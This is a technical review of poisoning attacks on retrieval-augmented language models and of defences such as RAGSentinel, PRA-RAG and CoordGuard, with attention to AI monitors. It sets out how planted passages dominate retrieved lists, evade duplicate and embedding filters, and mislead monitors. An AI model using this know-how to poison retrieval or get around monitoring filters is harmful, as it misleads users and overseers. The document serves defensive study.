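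This is a minimum-cut problem. The passages are points in a network between a "keep" terminal and a "discard" terminal, and the scores above are the strengths of the links. The set of links with the lowest total strength that separates the two terminals gives the best selection. Standard algorithms find this set exactly in time proportional to at most k³, so RADAR doesn't need to sample when there are 50 passages.

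"Exactly" means that the selection minimises the objective. Chen and colleagues prove that the minimum cut does this, but they don't prove a limit on how many planted passages the selection can withstand. If planted passages agree strongly with one another, keeping them could minimise the objective.

For a repeated question, RADAR adds its previous answer to the network as an extra point. If π is the earlier confidence in that answer and L is the average support for it in the new passages, the updated score for keeping it is

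$$\frac{\pi L}{\pi L+(1-\pi)(1-L)}$$

Confidence in an answer falls from 0.8 to 0.63 if the new support is 0.3, and to 0.31 if the new support is only 0.1. A few contrary passages therefore don't immediately displace a well-supported answer. RADAR compares this confidence with a similar score, based on contradictions, for discarding the old answer.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on 500 questions whose answers change over the years, with 50 search results for each date. The other defences have no memory, so they received all earlier search results as well as the new ones. The table gives results for DeepSeek with one injected instruction.

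| Method | Correct, no attack | Correct, attack at rank 1 | Attack succeeded, rank 1 | Correct, attack at rank 50 | Attack succeeded, rank 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG | 67.5% | 61.3% | 18.6% | 67.4% | 7.9% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 70.6% | 53.6% | 42.7% | 68.7% | 6.0% |
| RADAR | 74.0% | 63.6% | 17.9% | 70.1% | 6.0% |

ReliabilityRAG's weakness at rank 1 probably comes from how steeply its weights fall with rank. With 50 passages, it gives the first about 175 times the weight of the last, while RADAR's rank factor varies less than threefold. RADAR was still vulnerable when several high-ranked passages were poisoned. On RealtimeQA, instructions in the top three of 50 passages succeeded against it 30% of the time, compared with 25% against RobustRAG.

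Even without an attack, RADAR's accuracy on the changing questions fell from 74% to 54% when Chen and colleagues removed its memory. But the memory can also preserve an error. In one failure, only one search result contained the new correct answer, and a planted passage ranked above it. RADAR discarded the new evidence and kept the outdated answer.

The wrong group of answers can win even without an attacker. When asked who won the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, RADAR named only Maria Ressa because many of the separate answers left out the other winner, Dmitry Muratov. The incomplete answers supported one another and outweighed the complete ones.

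A monitor that rechecks the same website or account could use this kind of memory to resist a sudden burst of planted passages. The memory would not protect the first verdict, and if an attacker corrupted that verdict, the memory would bias the next check towards the wrong answer. An operator could reduce this risk by having a person confirm the first verdict before the system stores it.

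## Filtering by position in a model's internal space: RAGSentinel and PRA-RAG

ReliabilityRAG and RADAR get a separate answer from each passage and compare the answers. RAGSentinel and PRA-RAG, both from 2026, instead compare the vectors that a model computes while reading the passages. Each vector is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that gives a text's position in the model's internal space, where texts with similar meanings tend to be close together. If the honest passages form a cluster and the planted ones lie outside it, a filter can remove the planted ones without determining which claim is true.

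### Why the geometric median resists a corrupted minority

A filter of this kind has to find the centre of the honest cluster while some of the vectors are the attacker's. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors:

$$c=\arg\min_{y}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\|y-z_i\|$$

It is as if every vector pulled on c with the same force at any distance, and c settled where the pulls cancel. Moving a planted vector farther out therefore doesn't strengthen its pull. If c drifted far from the honest cluster, the honest vectors would all pull it back in nearly the same direction, and a planted minority couldn't balance them. The mean instead minimises squared distances, so a vector's pull on it grows with distance.

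The method came to AI from distributed training, where many machines each send a server a vector, their suggested change to a model, and the server averages the vectors. Researchers call a machine that sends arbitrary vectors "Byzantine". *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that a single Byzantine machine can make any weighted average equal any vector it chooses. The paper also shows that choosing the vector with the smallest total squared distance to the others fails against two colluding machines. One submits a remote vector that shifts the mean, and the other submits the shifted mean, which the rule then selects. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) groups the machines into batches and takes the geometric median of the batch averages. It proves that training with this method still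 works when slightly fewer than half of the machines are Byzantine.

Both proofs assume that the honest machines' data come from the same source, so their vectors differ only by chance. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) and found that the breakdown point falls to 1/(2 + B²), where B measures how quickly the honest vectors spread out as their average gets longer. The breakdown point is 33% when B is 1 and 17% when B is 2. These figures are for training and don't carry over directly to passages, but a vote among passages also tolerates fewer poisoned ones when the honest ones disagree.

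### How RAGSentinel scores a passage

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the geometric median to filter retrieved passages. The filter relies on a separate model, called the surrogate encoder, which by default is BGE-M3, an open model that turns text into vectors. The answering model receives only the passages that get through the filter.

The encoder runs once on the question alone and once on the question with each passage, so ten passages take eleven runs. Subtracting the question-only vector from each question-and-passage vector gives a shift vector, which records how that passage changed the encoder's internal state.

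The filter then discards the dimensions that barely respond to any passage and caps the length of each shift vector. The cap is the median length plus the median absolute deviation, so one extreme passage can't raise it much.

Next, the filter subtracts the average of the clipped vectors from each one. The passages all concern the same question, so their vectors share a large component, and removing it should leave what is distinctive about each passage's claim.

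The filter computes the geometric median of the resulting vectors. It then gives each passage a distance d, which is a weighted average of the passage's cosine distance from the median and its average cosine distance from its nearest neighbours (four of them when k = 10). Cosine distance depends only on the angle between two vectors and ranges from 0, when they point the same way, to 2, when they point in opposite directions.

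With ten passages, let R be the fifth-smallest distance. The filter keeps every passage within

$$R_{\text{adp}}=\Big(1+\frac{1}{1+\sigma_d}\Big)R$$

where σ_d measures how widely the distances vary. The cutoff therefore lies between R and 2R. If more than five passages remain, only the five with the smallest distances go to the answering model.

### The theorem and its three assumptions

Quan and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the filter passes on exactly half of the passages (rounded up), all of them honest. The theorem has three assumptions:

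- Fewer than half of the retrieved passages are planted.
- The honest vectors agree. Their centre lies at least some distance r₀ from zero, no two of them are more than Δ apart, and the angles between them are small.
- Every planted vector differs in direction from every honest one by a cosine distance of at least γ.

These quantities must also satisfy several inequalities. The first concerns how far the planted passages can pull the median from the honest centre, which the proof limits to

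$$\eta=\frac{k}{k-2k'}\,\Delta$$

The theorem requires r₀ to be greater than η, because otherwise the median could be zero and have no direction to compare with.

For ten passages, the factor k/(k − 2k') is 1.25 with one planted passage, 1.67 with two, 2.5 with three and 5 with four, so the guarantee weakens well before half the passages are planted. Much of this weakening comes from the proof, not from the median. Minsker (2013), in *Geometric median and robust estimation in Banach spaces*, had already proved a tighter bound for ordinary Euclidean distance. Its factor is (1 − α)/√(1 − 2α), where α is the share of corrupt vectors, which gives 1.01, 1.03, 1.11 and 1.34 for the same four cases.

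### Checking the assumptions by hand

Subtracting the average makes the k vectors sum to zero. The honest vectors and the planted ones must therefore cancel out, so their centres point in opposite directions and have lengths in the ratio

$$\frac{\|\mu_{\text{honest}}\|}{\|\mu_{\text{planted}}\|}=\frac{k'}{k-k'}$$

This helps with the third assumption, because a tight honest cluster then points almost directly away from a single planted passage. But it makes the second assumption hard to meet. If one of ten passages is planted and its vector has length 9, the honest centre has length 1. The theorem requires 1.25Δ to be less than 1, so no two of the nine honest vectors can be more than 0.8 apart, which is about 9% of the planted vector's length.

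| Planted passages of 10 | Length of honest centre | Largest honest spread allowed | The same with Minsker's factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | none | none |
| 1 | 11% | 9% | 11% |
| 2 | 25% | 15% | 24% |
| 3 | 43% | 17% | 39% |
| 4 | 67% | 13% | 50% |

Each percentage is a share of the planted centre's length. The sharper factor matters a lot with three or four planted passages but very little with one, where the main problem is that the honest centre is so close to zero.

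The theorem's last inequality is even stricter. It depends on the weight given to the nearest neighbours, which is about 0.2 in the paper's worked examples. At that weight, the limit for one planted passage falls from 9% to about 2%, even if the planted vector points directly away from the honest ones. Clipping also limits the planted vector's length, so an attacker can't make the condition easy to meet by planting an extreme passage.

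Most of a monitor's queries will probably retrieve no planted passages. In that case, the honest centre is exactly zero and the second assumption fails. The filter still discards at least half of the passages, and the theorem doesn't show that the ones it keeps are representative.

Quan and colleagues don't report r₀, Δ or γ for real passages, so the experiments don't establish how often the theorem applies. The three worked examples, each with two planted passages among ten, provide some evidence. The theorem applies only if the nearest planted passage is farther out than the farthest honest one, by more than the honest passage's distance divided by 1 + σ_d. Only the second example passes this check. In the first, the gap is 1.28 and would need to exceed 1.73. In the third, one planted passage is at 1.84, closer in than two honest ones at 1.92 and 1.95.

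The examples list distances as high as 3.96, although the formula can't give a value above 2, so they must use a different scale from the one described. Multiplying all the distances by a constant wouldn't change the result of the check.

The filter removed both planted passages in all three examples, including the two where the theorem can't have applied. It evidently also works in cases the proof doesn't cover, so experiments are a better guide to its performance than the proof.

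### What RAGSentinel achieved

The main tests used ten passages, one of them planted, and covered three answering models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, three question sets and three kinds of attack. Attacks succeeded 3% to 11% of the time with the defence, compared with 24% to 65% without it. Quan and colleagues then increased the number of planted passages, using Mistral-7B and the PoisonedRAG attack. The table gives averages over the three question sets.

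| Planted passages of 10 | Correct answers | Attack success | Attack success when subtracting only the honest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 6% | 5% |
| 2 | 61% | 12% | 10% |
| 3 | 53% | 22% | 19% |
| 4 | 44% | 36% | 33% |

With two planted passages, attack success stayed below 14% on every question set. It then rose faster with each additional passage, and Quan and colleagues report that the attacker's answers outnumber correct ones only at around four or more. With five, accuracy on Natural Questions was 31%.

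The last column comes from a version that an operator couldn't build, because it requires knowing which passages are honest. It subtracts the average of the honest passages, which puts the honest centre at exactly zero, so the theorem can never apply. Yet this version had the lowest attack success of the five that Quan and colleagues compared.

It is also hard to tell how much the geometric median contributes. When Quan and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary mean, average attack success with one planted passage rose from about 6% to 11%, and they conclude that a robust centre is critical. But the vectors already sum to zero at this stage, so their mean is zero and has no direction. As described, the test therefore compared the median with an almost meaningless reference point rather than a less robust estimate of the centre. Removing any of the other main components also raised attack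 success to about 10% or 11%.

The loss of accuracy on clean passages varied by model. Mistral lost between 0 and 5 percentage points and Qwen-2.5-7B between 2 and 6, but Llama-3.1-8B lost 7, 15 and 14 points on the three question sets. A defence can therefore block most attacks and still get many answers wrong. With Llama on MS MARCO, one planted passage succeeded 5% of the time against RAGSentinel and 8% against TrustRAG, a defence that also draws on the model's own knowledge. But RAGSentinel answered 71% of the questions correctly and TrustRAG 89%. For a monitor with only two possible verdicts, accuracy matters more than the attack success rate.

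RAGSentinel is fairly fast. It took about one second per question, compared with half a second without a defence and about three seconds for RobustRAG in the same tests.

### An attacker who knows the filter but not the encoder

Quan and colleagues argue that a false claim leaves a trace in the encoder's internal space that an attacker can't erase by rewording the passage. They tested this with three attackers who knew every step of the filter but not which encoder it used. Each had 50 candidate passages per question and chose the one most likely to get past a particular step. These attacks succeeded 3% to 11% of the time, compared with 4% to 9% for the ordinary attack on the same question sets.

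The attackers simulated the filter with BGE-M3, which is also the defender's default encoder. If the defender used that default here, the attackers had guessed the encoder correctly, and the test was harder for the filter than its description suggests. The test was also easy in one way, because the attackers could only choose among passages already written for a different purpose and couldn't revise them in response to the filter's scores.

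The paper lists an attacker with direct access to the encoder as an open problem. Such access may not be hard to get, since Quan and colleagues recommend using any off-the-shelf open encoder, which an attacker can also download. An operator could train a private encoder or choose one at random for each query, but nobody has measured how much either would help here.

### PRA-RAG and the majority of subsets

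*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looks for a cluster among small groups of passages instead of single ones. By default, the system retrieves eight passages and forms all 56 possible subsets of three. It joins the three passage vectors in each subset end to end into one long vector, then measures the angle between every pair of these long vectors. It then looks for the smallest ball that contains more than half of the subsets and selects the subset at its centre.

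Finding the exact centre can be very slow, so the system uses a shortcut from *Center Smoothing* (2021) and tries only the subsets' own vectors as centres. The resulting ball has at most twice the smallest possible radius.

Finally, the system averages the vectors of the three selected passages, giving more weight to those that match the question better. Open models receive this average directly. For closed models such as GPT-5-mini, Llama3-8B first turns the average back into text.

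The guarantee requires more than half of the subsets to be free of planted passages:

$$\binom{k-k'}{n}>\frac12\binom{k}{n}$$

where n is the subset size. This is much stricter than an honest majority of passages, because one planted passage contaminates every subset that contains it. With eight passages and subsets of three, one planted passage leaves 35 clean subsets out of 56, but two leave only 20.

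| Passages retrieved | Subset size | Most planted passages allowed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 12.5% |
| 12 | 3 | 2 | 17% |
| 12 | 5 | 1 | 8% |
| 20 | 3 | 3 | 15% |
| 20 | 5 | 2 | 10% |

With subsets of three, the filter can tolerate at most about 21% planted passages, however many the system retrieves. The main experiments use a nominal poisoning rate of 20%, but 20% of eight passages rounds down to one, which is 12.5%.

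When a clean majority exists, Tan and colleagues can bound how far an attack moves the selected subset's vector. The ball around the clean choice and the ball around the attacked choice each contain more than half of the same subsets, so they must overlap, and their centres can't be farther apart than the sum of their radii. With the shortcut, that sum is at most three times a radius R. But R must be large enough to account for every subset the attacker might have contaminated. With one planted passage in eight, this means reaching 50 of the 56 subsets.

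The resulting bounds are loose. Under attack, they range from 0.84 to 2.34 radians (48 to 134 degrees), and the largest possible angle is 180 degrees.

The bound applies even if honest and planted passages have similar vectors, and PRA-RAG states in its main text that the method doesn't depend on separating them. But limiting the movement doesn't ensure that the selected subset is clean. To ensure that, PRA-RAG assumes in its appendix that there is a gap between clean and contaminated subsets, and acknowledges that no method based on position can guarantee a clean choice without one. This assumption is much the same as RAGSentinel's third.

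### PRA-RAG's results

With one planted passage in eight, attack success against PRA-RAG was between 0% and 9% across six models, three question sets and four attacks. As with RAGSentinel, the accuracy figures are less favourable. On HotpotQA with Mistral-7B, PRA-RAG reduced the PoisonedRAG attack's success to 3%, compared with 24% for RobustRAG, but answered only 37% of questions correctly, compared with RobustRAG's 56%.

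Much of the protection seems to come from averaging the vectors rather than from choosing the subset. When Tan and colleagues gave Mistral the text of the three selected passages instead of their averaged vector, attack success rose from 1% to 9% on Natural Questions and from 3% to 11% on HotpotQA. Averaging probably dilutes a false claim, but it could also blur the exact dates and names that a monitor needs.

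The method also worked outside the range of its guarantee, which requires a majority of the subsets to be clean. With four of 20 passages planted, only 49% of the subsets of three and 28% of the subsets of five are clean, but attack success was still no more than 3%. The paper reports bounds for these runs too, even though they don't meet its certification procedure's requirement.

Larger searches use a random sample of 200 subsets, which cut the time for 16 passages on Natural Questions from 68 seconds to 11. Tan and colleagues show that the sampled radius is, with high probability, no larger than the true one. A radius that is too small is unsafe here because it makes the limit on damage too low. The sampled bounds usually differed from the full ones by less than 3%, but this isn't guaranteed.

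### A bounded vector can still produce a different verdict

As with an average of scores, limiting how far a vector can move protects the verdict only if the clean vector is farther than that limit from the point where the verdict changes. Tan and colleagues calculate how far the vector can move but not how far it must move to change the language model's answer, and there is no standard way to measure the second distance.

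A monitor could replace the language model with a linear classifier, for which the distance to the decision boundary is easy to calculate. If the classifier's flat boundary passes through zero, no vector is more than 90 degrees from it. Even if the bounds applied directly to the vector being classified, those for Vicuna-7B under attack would all be too large to certify any verdict, at 99 degrees or more. Those for Mistral run from 69 to 89 degrees, so they could certify only verdicts on which the classifier was extremely confident.

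The vector in the proof also differs from the one the model receives. The bound applies to three vectors joined end to end, but the model receives their weighted average. Attackers write planted passages to match the question, so any that get into the selected subset are likely to receive extra weight.

RAGSentinel's theorem instead guarantees that no planted text reaches the answering model, but the monitor's verdict could still change. A planted passage affects the clipping limit, the average and the median, so it can change which five honest passages the filter keeps. The monitor would then read only honest text, but different text from before the attack. She et al. found that harmless documents alone can change a guardrail's verdict.

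Filtering by consensus can also work against a monitor, because an honest passage with unusual and important content could look like an outlier. In RAGSentinel's second worked example, the question was which network broadcast a television episode. The honest passage closest to the consensus described an educational video about teenage love, and the passage that named the network was more than twice as far from the consensus. The filter still kept that passage. But if nine retrieved passages describe an account's normal activity and one records its misuse, the filter may remove the record of misuse first.

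## When three planted passages become a majority of five

RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG and RAGSentinel offer guarantees only when clean passages outnumber planted ones in the list the model reads. An attacker with a tiny share of the collection can still break that condition by writing passages to match the query, because the search step chooses the best matches.

### A tiny share of the collection, most of the list

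In *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, Li and colleagues measured poison occupancy, the attacker's share of the retrieved passages. For each of 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, they had a language model write three passages supporting the same wrong answer. The answering model, Qwen2.5-7B, then read the five highest-ranked passages. At least one planted passage was among the five in 94.1% of cases. All three appeared in 52.9%, giving the attacker 60% of the list.

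Random retrieval would almost never put three planted passages among the five. If the search step drew five passages at random, the attacker's chance of a majority would follow the formula given earlier for five independent judges, with p as the attacker's share of the collection. An attacker who had written a tenth of the collection would have a 0.9% chance, and would need to have written about 52% of it to reach 52.9%. With three planted passages among 2.7 million, the chance that a random draw of five includes all three is about three in a billion billion.

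The test made the attack easier because the planted passages skipped the keyword search. The researchers added them to a pool of 50 passages that the search had already fetched, and a second model, Contriever, picked the best five. When Li and colleagues put the planted passages in the collection itself, at least one reached the top five in 76.6% of cases and all three did in 19.9%, a large drop but still far more than chance.

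Other measurements from whole collections also show that planted passages rank well. Su and colleagues planted five passages per question among the 2.7 million that accompany Natural Questions and tested five retrieval models. At least one planted passage reached the top ten for 83% to 99% of questions, depending on the model, and ranked first for 47% to 88%.

An attacker doesn't need more passages when the collection is larger. Pathak and Sharma (2026) found in *Coverage Is Not Containment* that two planted documents took two of the top ten places, six took six, and ten took essentially all of them. A planted document competes only with documents close to the same query, so the number needed depends on k, the number of documents retrieved. In their end-to-end test, ten documents written as ordinary text filled the whole list, although they made up 0.01% of the 100,000 documents in the collection.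 Qwen2.5-7B then repeated the planted claim for 88% of the targeted queries.

### A heavily poisoned collection that did little harm

The share of the collection that is poisoned can also overstate how severe an attack is. In *RAGuard*, Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026) poisoned 10% and then 20% of a small dataset built from Natural Questions. With an ordinary retrieval model and no defence, the attacks succeeded 10.1% of the time at 10% poisoning and 2.9% of the time at 20%.

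The attacks were weak. At most one of the five passages the model read for each question was poisoned, and that passage was a rewrite of the true one, made without trying to exploit the retrieval model. An attack counted as a success only if the poisoned passage ranked above the true one and misled the model. The success rates cover only questions where the search returned a poisoned passage, which were 69 questions at 10% poisoning and 139 at 20%. They correspond to seven and four successful attacks, too few to show that doubling the poison made the system safer.

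| Test | Planted share of the collection | Planted passages in the model's list | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, per question | 0.0002% | about 96% of 5 | 97% |
| Pathak and Sharma, per query | 0.01% | 10 of 10 | 88% |
| Kumar and colleagues, 10% poisoned | 10% | at most 1 of 5 | 10% |
| Kumar and colleagues, 20% poisoned | 20% | at most 1 of 5 | 3% |

The models and questions differ between rows, so the success rates aren't closely comparable, but occupancy explains them far better than the planted passages' share of the collection does.

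Kumar and colleagues also built a filter suited to a single poisoned passage. The model answers once with all five passages, then again leaving out each passage in turn. The filter discards the passage whose removal changes the answer most, giving extra weight to removals that also make the model more certain. No attack succeeded against it on 69 questions, but that result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 4%.

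The filter stops working when planted passages support one another. If two passages state the same false fact, removing either one leaves the other in place, so the answer doesn't change and neither passage looks suspicious. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and propose repeating the removal step, but they haven't measured whether that works.

### Voting fails before the attacker has a majority

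Li and colleagues tested RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG on the same three-passage attack. Because the answers were only a few words long, both defences simply chose the most common answer, and their results were identical. When at least one planted passage was in the list, the attack succeeded 51.2% of the time against these defences and 57.6% against ordinary RAG. The defences also lowered accuracy on clean questions from 32.8% to 21.6%.

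The average hides a sharp change between one planted passage and two:

| Planted passages of 5 | Voting | No defence | CoordGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6% | – |
| 1 | 23% | 48% | 21% |
| 2 | 52% | 54% | 7% |
| 3 | 59% | 58% | 8% |

All the figures are attack success rates. CoordGuard is Li and colleagues' own defence. The voting column groups questions by how many planted passages happened to reach the top five, so harder questions may be more common in some rows. The other two columns come from a controlled test that changed only the number of planted passages and kept the question and the honest evidence the same. The top row of that test is the baseline, where the model gave the attacker's chosen answer 6% of the time with no attack.

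Two planted passages out of five leave an honest majority, which evidently isn't enough, probably because too few of the three honest passages contain the correct answer. If both planted passages yield the attacker's answer, the correct answer wins outright only when all three honest passages yield it. If each honest passage does so half the time, independently of the others, the correct answer wins the vote 12.5% of the time, ties 37.5% and loses 50%. With one planted passage and four honest ones, it wins 69% of the time and loses only 6%.

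An even chance is a generous assumption, because only 19% to 31% of the passages in Shen and colleagues' original search results contained the correct answer. If the chance were 25%, two planted passages would win the vote outright 84% of the time.

The test with passages planted in the collection supports this explanation. The attacker had a majority in only a fifth of cases, but the attack still succeeded 41.7% of the time against voting and 51.3% without a defence. If losing the majority were the main problem, voting should have done much better.

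Li and colleagues accept the guarantees for RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG but point out that the required conditions don't hold here. RobustRAG's certificate requires the correct answer to lead by more than k' votes among the untouched passages. With three untouched passages and two planted ones (k' = 2), only a 3 to 0 vote is enough. ReliabilityRAG's exact result assumes that the honest passages don't contradict each other.

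A monitor with fixed labels avoids votes split by wording, but it can still run short of honest passages that bear on the case.

### Deleting the passages that agree most

CoordGuard reverses the usual assumption and treats unusually strong agreement as a sign of coordination. It uses an embedding model to measure the similarity S_ij between each pair of passages and the similarity s_i between each passage and the question. It then gives each pair the weight

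$$W_{ij}=S_{ij}\,\min(s_i,s_j)$$

so a pair scores highly only if the passages resemble each other and both match the question. CoordGuard links the pairs whose weights stand well above the median, using the median absolute deviation as its unit of distance. The links divide the list into groups, and each group C of two or more passages gets the score

$$\Phi(C)=\bar S_C\times\bar s_C\times\ln(1+|C|)$$

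where the bars denote averages within the group. Three passages with an average similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.85 to the question score 1.06. Two passages with the same averages score 0.84. CoordGuard deletes the group with the highest score, and the model answers from the rest.

This reduced attack success from 57.6% to 16.7%, but it also reduced accuracy on clean questions from 32.8% to 19.2%, a loss of about two in five correct answers. CoordGuard found a group to delete in 90% of clean lists, nearly as often as in poisoned ones, and removed about half of the passages on average.

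Most blocked attacks still led to wrong answers. Among questions where the attack had succeeded without a defence, the model with CoordGuard gave the correct answer 21% of the time and a different wrong answer 61% of the time. Overall accuracy under attack rose only from 15.8% to 20.0%. On these figures, deleting the strongest group every time improves accuracy only if attackers have reached more than about three-quarters of the lists. An operator might still prefer a random error to one that an attacker chose, but if a monitor has only two possible verdicts, both errors are the same wrong verdict.

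A more cautious version deletes the group only if its score exceeds 80% of the scores from clean lists. With Contriever as the embedding model, this version kept clean accuracy at 31.5% and raised accuracy under attack to 21.2%, though the attack still succeeded 33.1% of the time. It improves overall accuracy once attackers poison about a fifth of the lists, so it is the more practical choice for most systems.

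CoordGuard loses accuracy on clean questions because honest passages about the same event also resemble one another and match a question about it. In 80% of these losses, the question depended on a single source, and CoordGuard deleted the passages from that source as a group. Near-duplicates accounted for only 1%, so removing duplicates beforehand wouldn't help. On HotpotQA, whose questions draw on more than one source, CoordGuard cut attack success from 73.5% to 30.9% and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.6 points.

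This is a serious weakness for a monitor. If three victims describe the same new scam, their reports will look alike and match a query about it, so CoordGuard may delete the best evidence in the list. Li and colleagues didn't test whether an attacker could hide a true warning by repeating it.

CoordGuard also has its own breakdown point, because it compares the similarity of each pair of passages with the median for all pairs. Five passages form ten pairs. Three planted passages form only three pairs among themselves, so the median still reflects the other seven. Four planted passages form six, so the median comes from the attacker's pairs and strong similarity looks normal. This may be why attack success against CoordGuard rose from 18% to 38% when Li and colleagues planted five passages per question instead of three.

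### Why a small attack is hard to hide

Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Through the Stealth Lens* that an attacker with just one or two passages can control an answer only if those passages have far more influence than the honest ones, and that this influence leaves a trace.

They define stealth with a game. A defender receives two retrieved lists for the same question, one clean and one poisoned, in random order, and has to pick out the poisoned one. The defender's advantage is

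$$\left|\Pr[\text{correct guess}]-\tfrac12\right|$$

and a perfectly stealthy attack keeps it at zero against every efficient defender. Choudhary and colleagues built a defender that measures how much attention the model pays to each passage while writing its answer. Attention is spread fairly evenly over clean lists, but it concentrates on a planted passage that contains the model's answer. The defender therefore picks the list with the more uneven attention. Against existing attacks with one planted passage in ten, it was right 83% of the time.

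The same measurement can be used to filter passages. The filter removes the passage with the most attention and repeats until attention is even enough or it has removed as many passages as the operator expects to be poisoned. On multiple-choice questions, averaged over three models and two attacks, accuracy under attack was 67% with the filter, 57% with RobustRAG's keyword method and 54% with no defence. About 5% of attacks succeeded against RobustRAG, compared with 10% against the filter, but RobustRAG lost more correct answers.

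An attacker can reduce the trace by repeatedly rewriting the planted passages to even out the attention. Choudhary and colleagues succeeded with this method up to 35% of the time, but it took as long as five hours per question on one processor, about a thousand times longer than the ordinary attack. It also required access to the model and to the honest passages in the list. They suspect that no attack can be both highly effective and perfectly stealthy, but they haven't proved it.

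The argument applies only when the planted passages are a minority. When most of the list supports the same false answer, as in the three-of-five attack, no single passage needs unusual influence, and attention evens out again. The filter also needs several honest passages that contain the correct answer, because one honest passage that decides the answer by itself will attract as much attention as a planted one.

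The attention filter catches a lone planted passage and CoordGuard catches a group, but both could also flag genuine records of misuse. In a list of routine records, the attention filter could flag a single such record for attracting too much attention, and CoordGuard could flag three matching ones for looking coordinated. An operator who ran both filters and deleted the flagged passages might therefore lose true warnings, and would probably do better to send those passages to a person.

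### Retrieving more passages

Retrieving more passages weakens the effect of a fixed number of planted ones, but only if the system counts votes. When Li and colleagues raised k from 5 to 20 and kept three planted passages, attack success against voting fell from about 51% to 21%. Without a defence, it was still 52% at k = 20. This matches Su and colleagues' finding that extra search results barely help a model that reads them all together.

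The attacker can respond to a larger k by planting more passages. A majority takes three passages when k is 5 and eleven when k is 20, and a language model can write the extra eight in moments. The attacker does this once per target, while the operator has to run fifteen extra readings on every query.

Extra passages help most when they contain relevant evidence. When Li and colleagues replaced the passages that CoordGuard had deleted with lower-ranked ones, correct answers rose from 21% to 40% among questions where the attack had originally succeeded. They had set up this test so that the lower ranks contained no planted passages. When they forced the deleted passages into the replacement pool, the replacement step reintroduced planted passages.

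An operator can also write honest passages that answer likely queries directly. Su and colleagues planted five such passages per question, using the same method as for the false ones. At least one reached the top ten for 93% to 100% of questions in the Natural Questions dataset, slightly more often than the false passages did. This defense suits a monitor that repeatedly looks up a company's rules or known kinds of fraud, but it can't help with a threat nobody has written about yet.

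### Counting sources instead of passages

If one author wrote all three planted passages, a monitor could give that author a single vote. Two honest passages from separate sources would then win 2 to 1. But it is hard to know which passages share a source.

The text alone can't settle this, as Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves with a simple example. ("Sybil" is the security term for one participant posing as many.) Suppose "safe" and "unsafe" are equally likely beforehand, and two reports, each right 70% of the time, both say "unsafe". If the second report is a copy of the first, the probability of "unsafe" is 70%. If the reports are independent, it is

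$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2+0.3^2}\approx 84.5\%$$

The monitor receives the same two reports in both cases, so a rule based only on their content must give the same answer in both. That answer must be wrong by at least 7.2 percentage points in one of the cases.

Bara also measured the effect of counting repeated readings of one document as independent evidence. A small language model read a memo about a fictional company up to 32 times and estimated the company's revenue each time. With one reading, the 95% confidence interval contained the true figure 94% of the time. With 32 readings treated as independent, the interval became far too narrow and contained the true figure only 26% of the time. With sixteen readings of sixteen separate memos, it contained the true figure 93% of the time.

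The formula for the effective number of judges also applies here. Bara's estimates imply a correlation of about 0.81 between the errors of two readings of the same memo, so 32 readings are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. The correlation is high partly because the memo can be wrong and partly because the same model tends to misread it in the same way.

Duplicate filters are a poor substitute for knowing where each passage came from. In *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, Lee and Kim (2026) compared groups of six nearly identical planted passages with groups of six reworded ones. A filter based on shared words caught every identical group and none of the reworded groups. An embedding filter caught 86% of the reworded groups and wrongly flagged 1.8% of pairs of honest passages on the same topic. Catching 99% of the reworded groups raised that false alarm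 rate to 12%.

Rewording also made the attack more precise. Lee and Kim gave Qwen2.5-72B ten passages, six planted and two containing the correct answer. The model gave the attacker's answer to 4.0% of questions when the planted passages were nearly identical and to 22.8% when they were reworded. But it answered correctly only 16% of the time with the nearly identical passages and 19% with the reworded ones, so the nearly identical ones hurt accuracy as much. Filtering out exact copies is therefore still worthwhile for a monitor with two possible verdicts.

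A monitor that counts sources needs records from outside the text, such as the account that added a document, the website it came from or its editing history. But Bara notes that contributors can lie about where their information came from, and that two documents may both rely on a third that isn't recorded. An attacker can also open several accounts or websites. Counting sources still makes it harder to plant a majority, because obtaining a credible new source takes more work than writing another passage.

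### Controlling who can write to the collection

Pathak and Sharma studied a gate that screens new documents when they arrive and rejects any that are likely to appear in the results for many different queries. The gate misses targeted attacks, in which each planted document is relevant to only one query.

They then trained a classifier to examine whole batches of new documents. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 4.2% of attacks. The difficulty is that a group of planted documents on a narrow subject can look just like a legitimate upload on a narrow subject. If A is the distribution of attack batches and B the distribution of honest ones, any test of the documents satisfies

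$$\text{detection rate}-\text{false-alarm rate}\le \mathrm{TV}(A,B)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that A and B give to any event. When the two distributions are nearly the same, no classifier can do much better than guessing.

The 4.2% figure depends heavily on the honest batches used for comparison. The classifier separated attacks perfectly from real batches of documents on ordinary and niche subjects, but it failed when the researchers moved honest batches to the same thinly covered regions of the embedding space as the attacks. The result is most relevant to collections that often receive material on subjects they have barely covered, as many collections of new threats do.

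Pathak and Sharma had more success by waiting to see which queries retrieved the new documents. Documents about a legitimate new topic usually turn up for several different queries, while planted ones may turn up only for the query they target. A detector based on this pattern caught all 300 test attacks, with false alarms on 1% of the clean queries. An attacker could evade it by waiting until the documents are no longer new or by sending extra queries. A monitor may also produce more false alarms than the test did, because the first honest reports of a new scam are recent and few queries will have retrieved them.

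Checks on the author's identity avoid the bound because they use information that isn't in the documents. They can also limit k', and voting defences need that limit but can't work it out from the votes. For example, an operator could reserve four of the five places for documents that employees have approved and leave one for material that outsiders can write. As long as no planted passage is approved, k' is at most 1 however many an attacker plants, and a 4 to 1 vote passes the live check described for RobustRAG.

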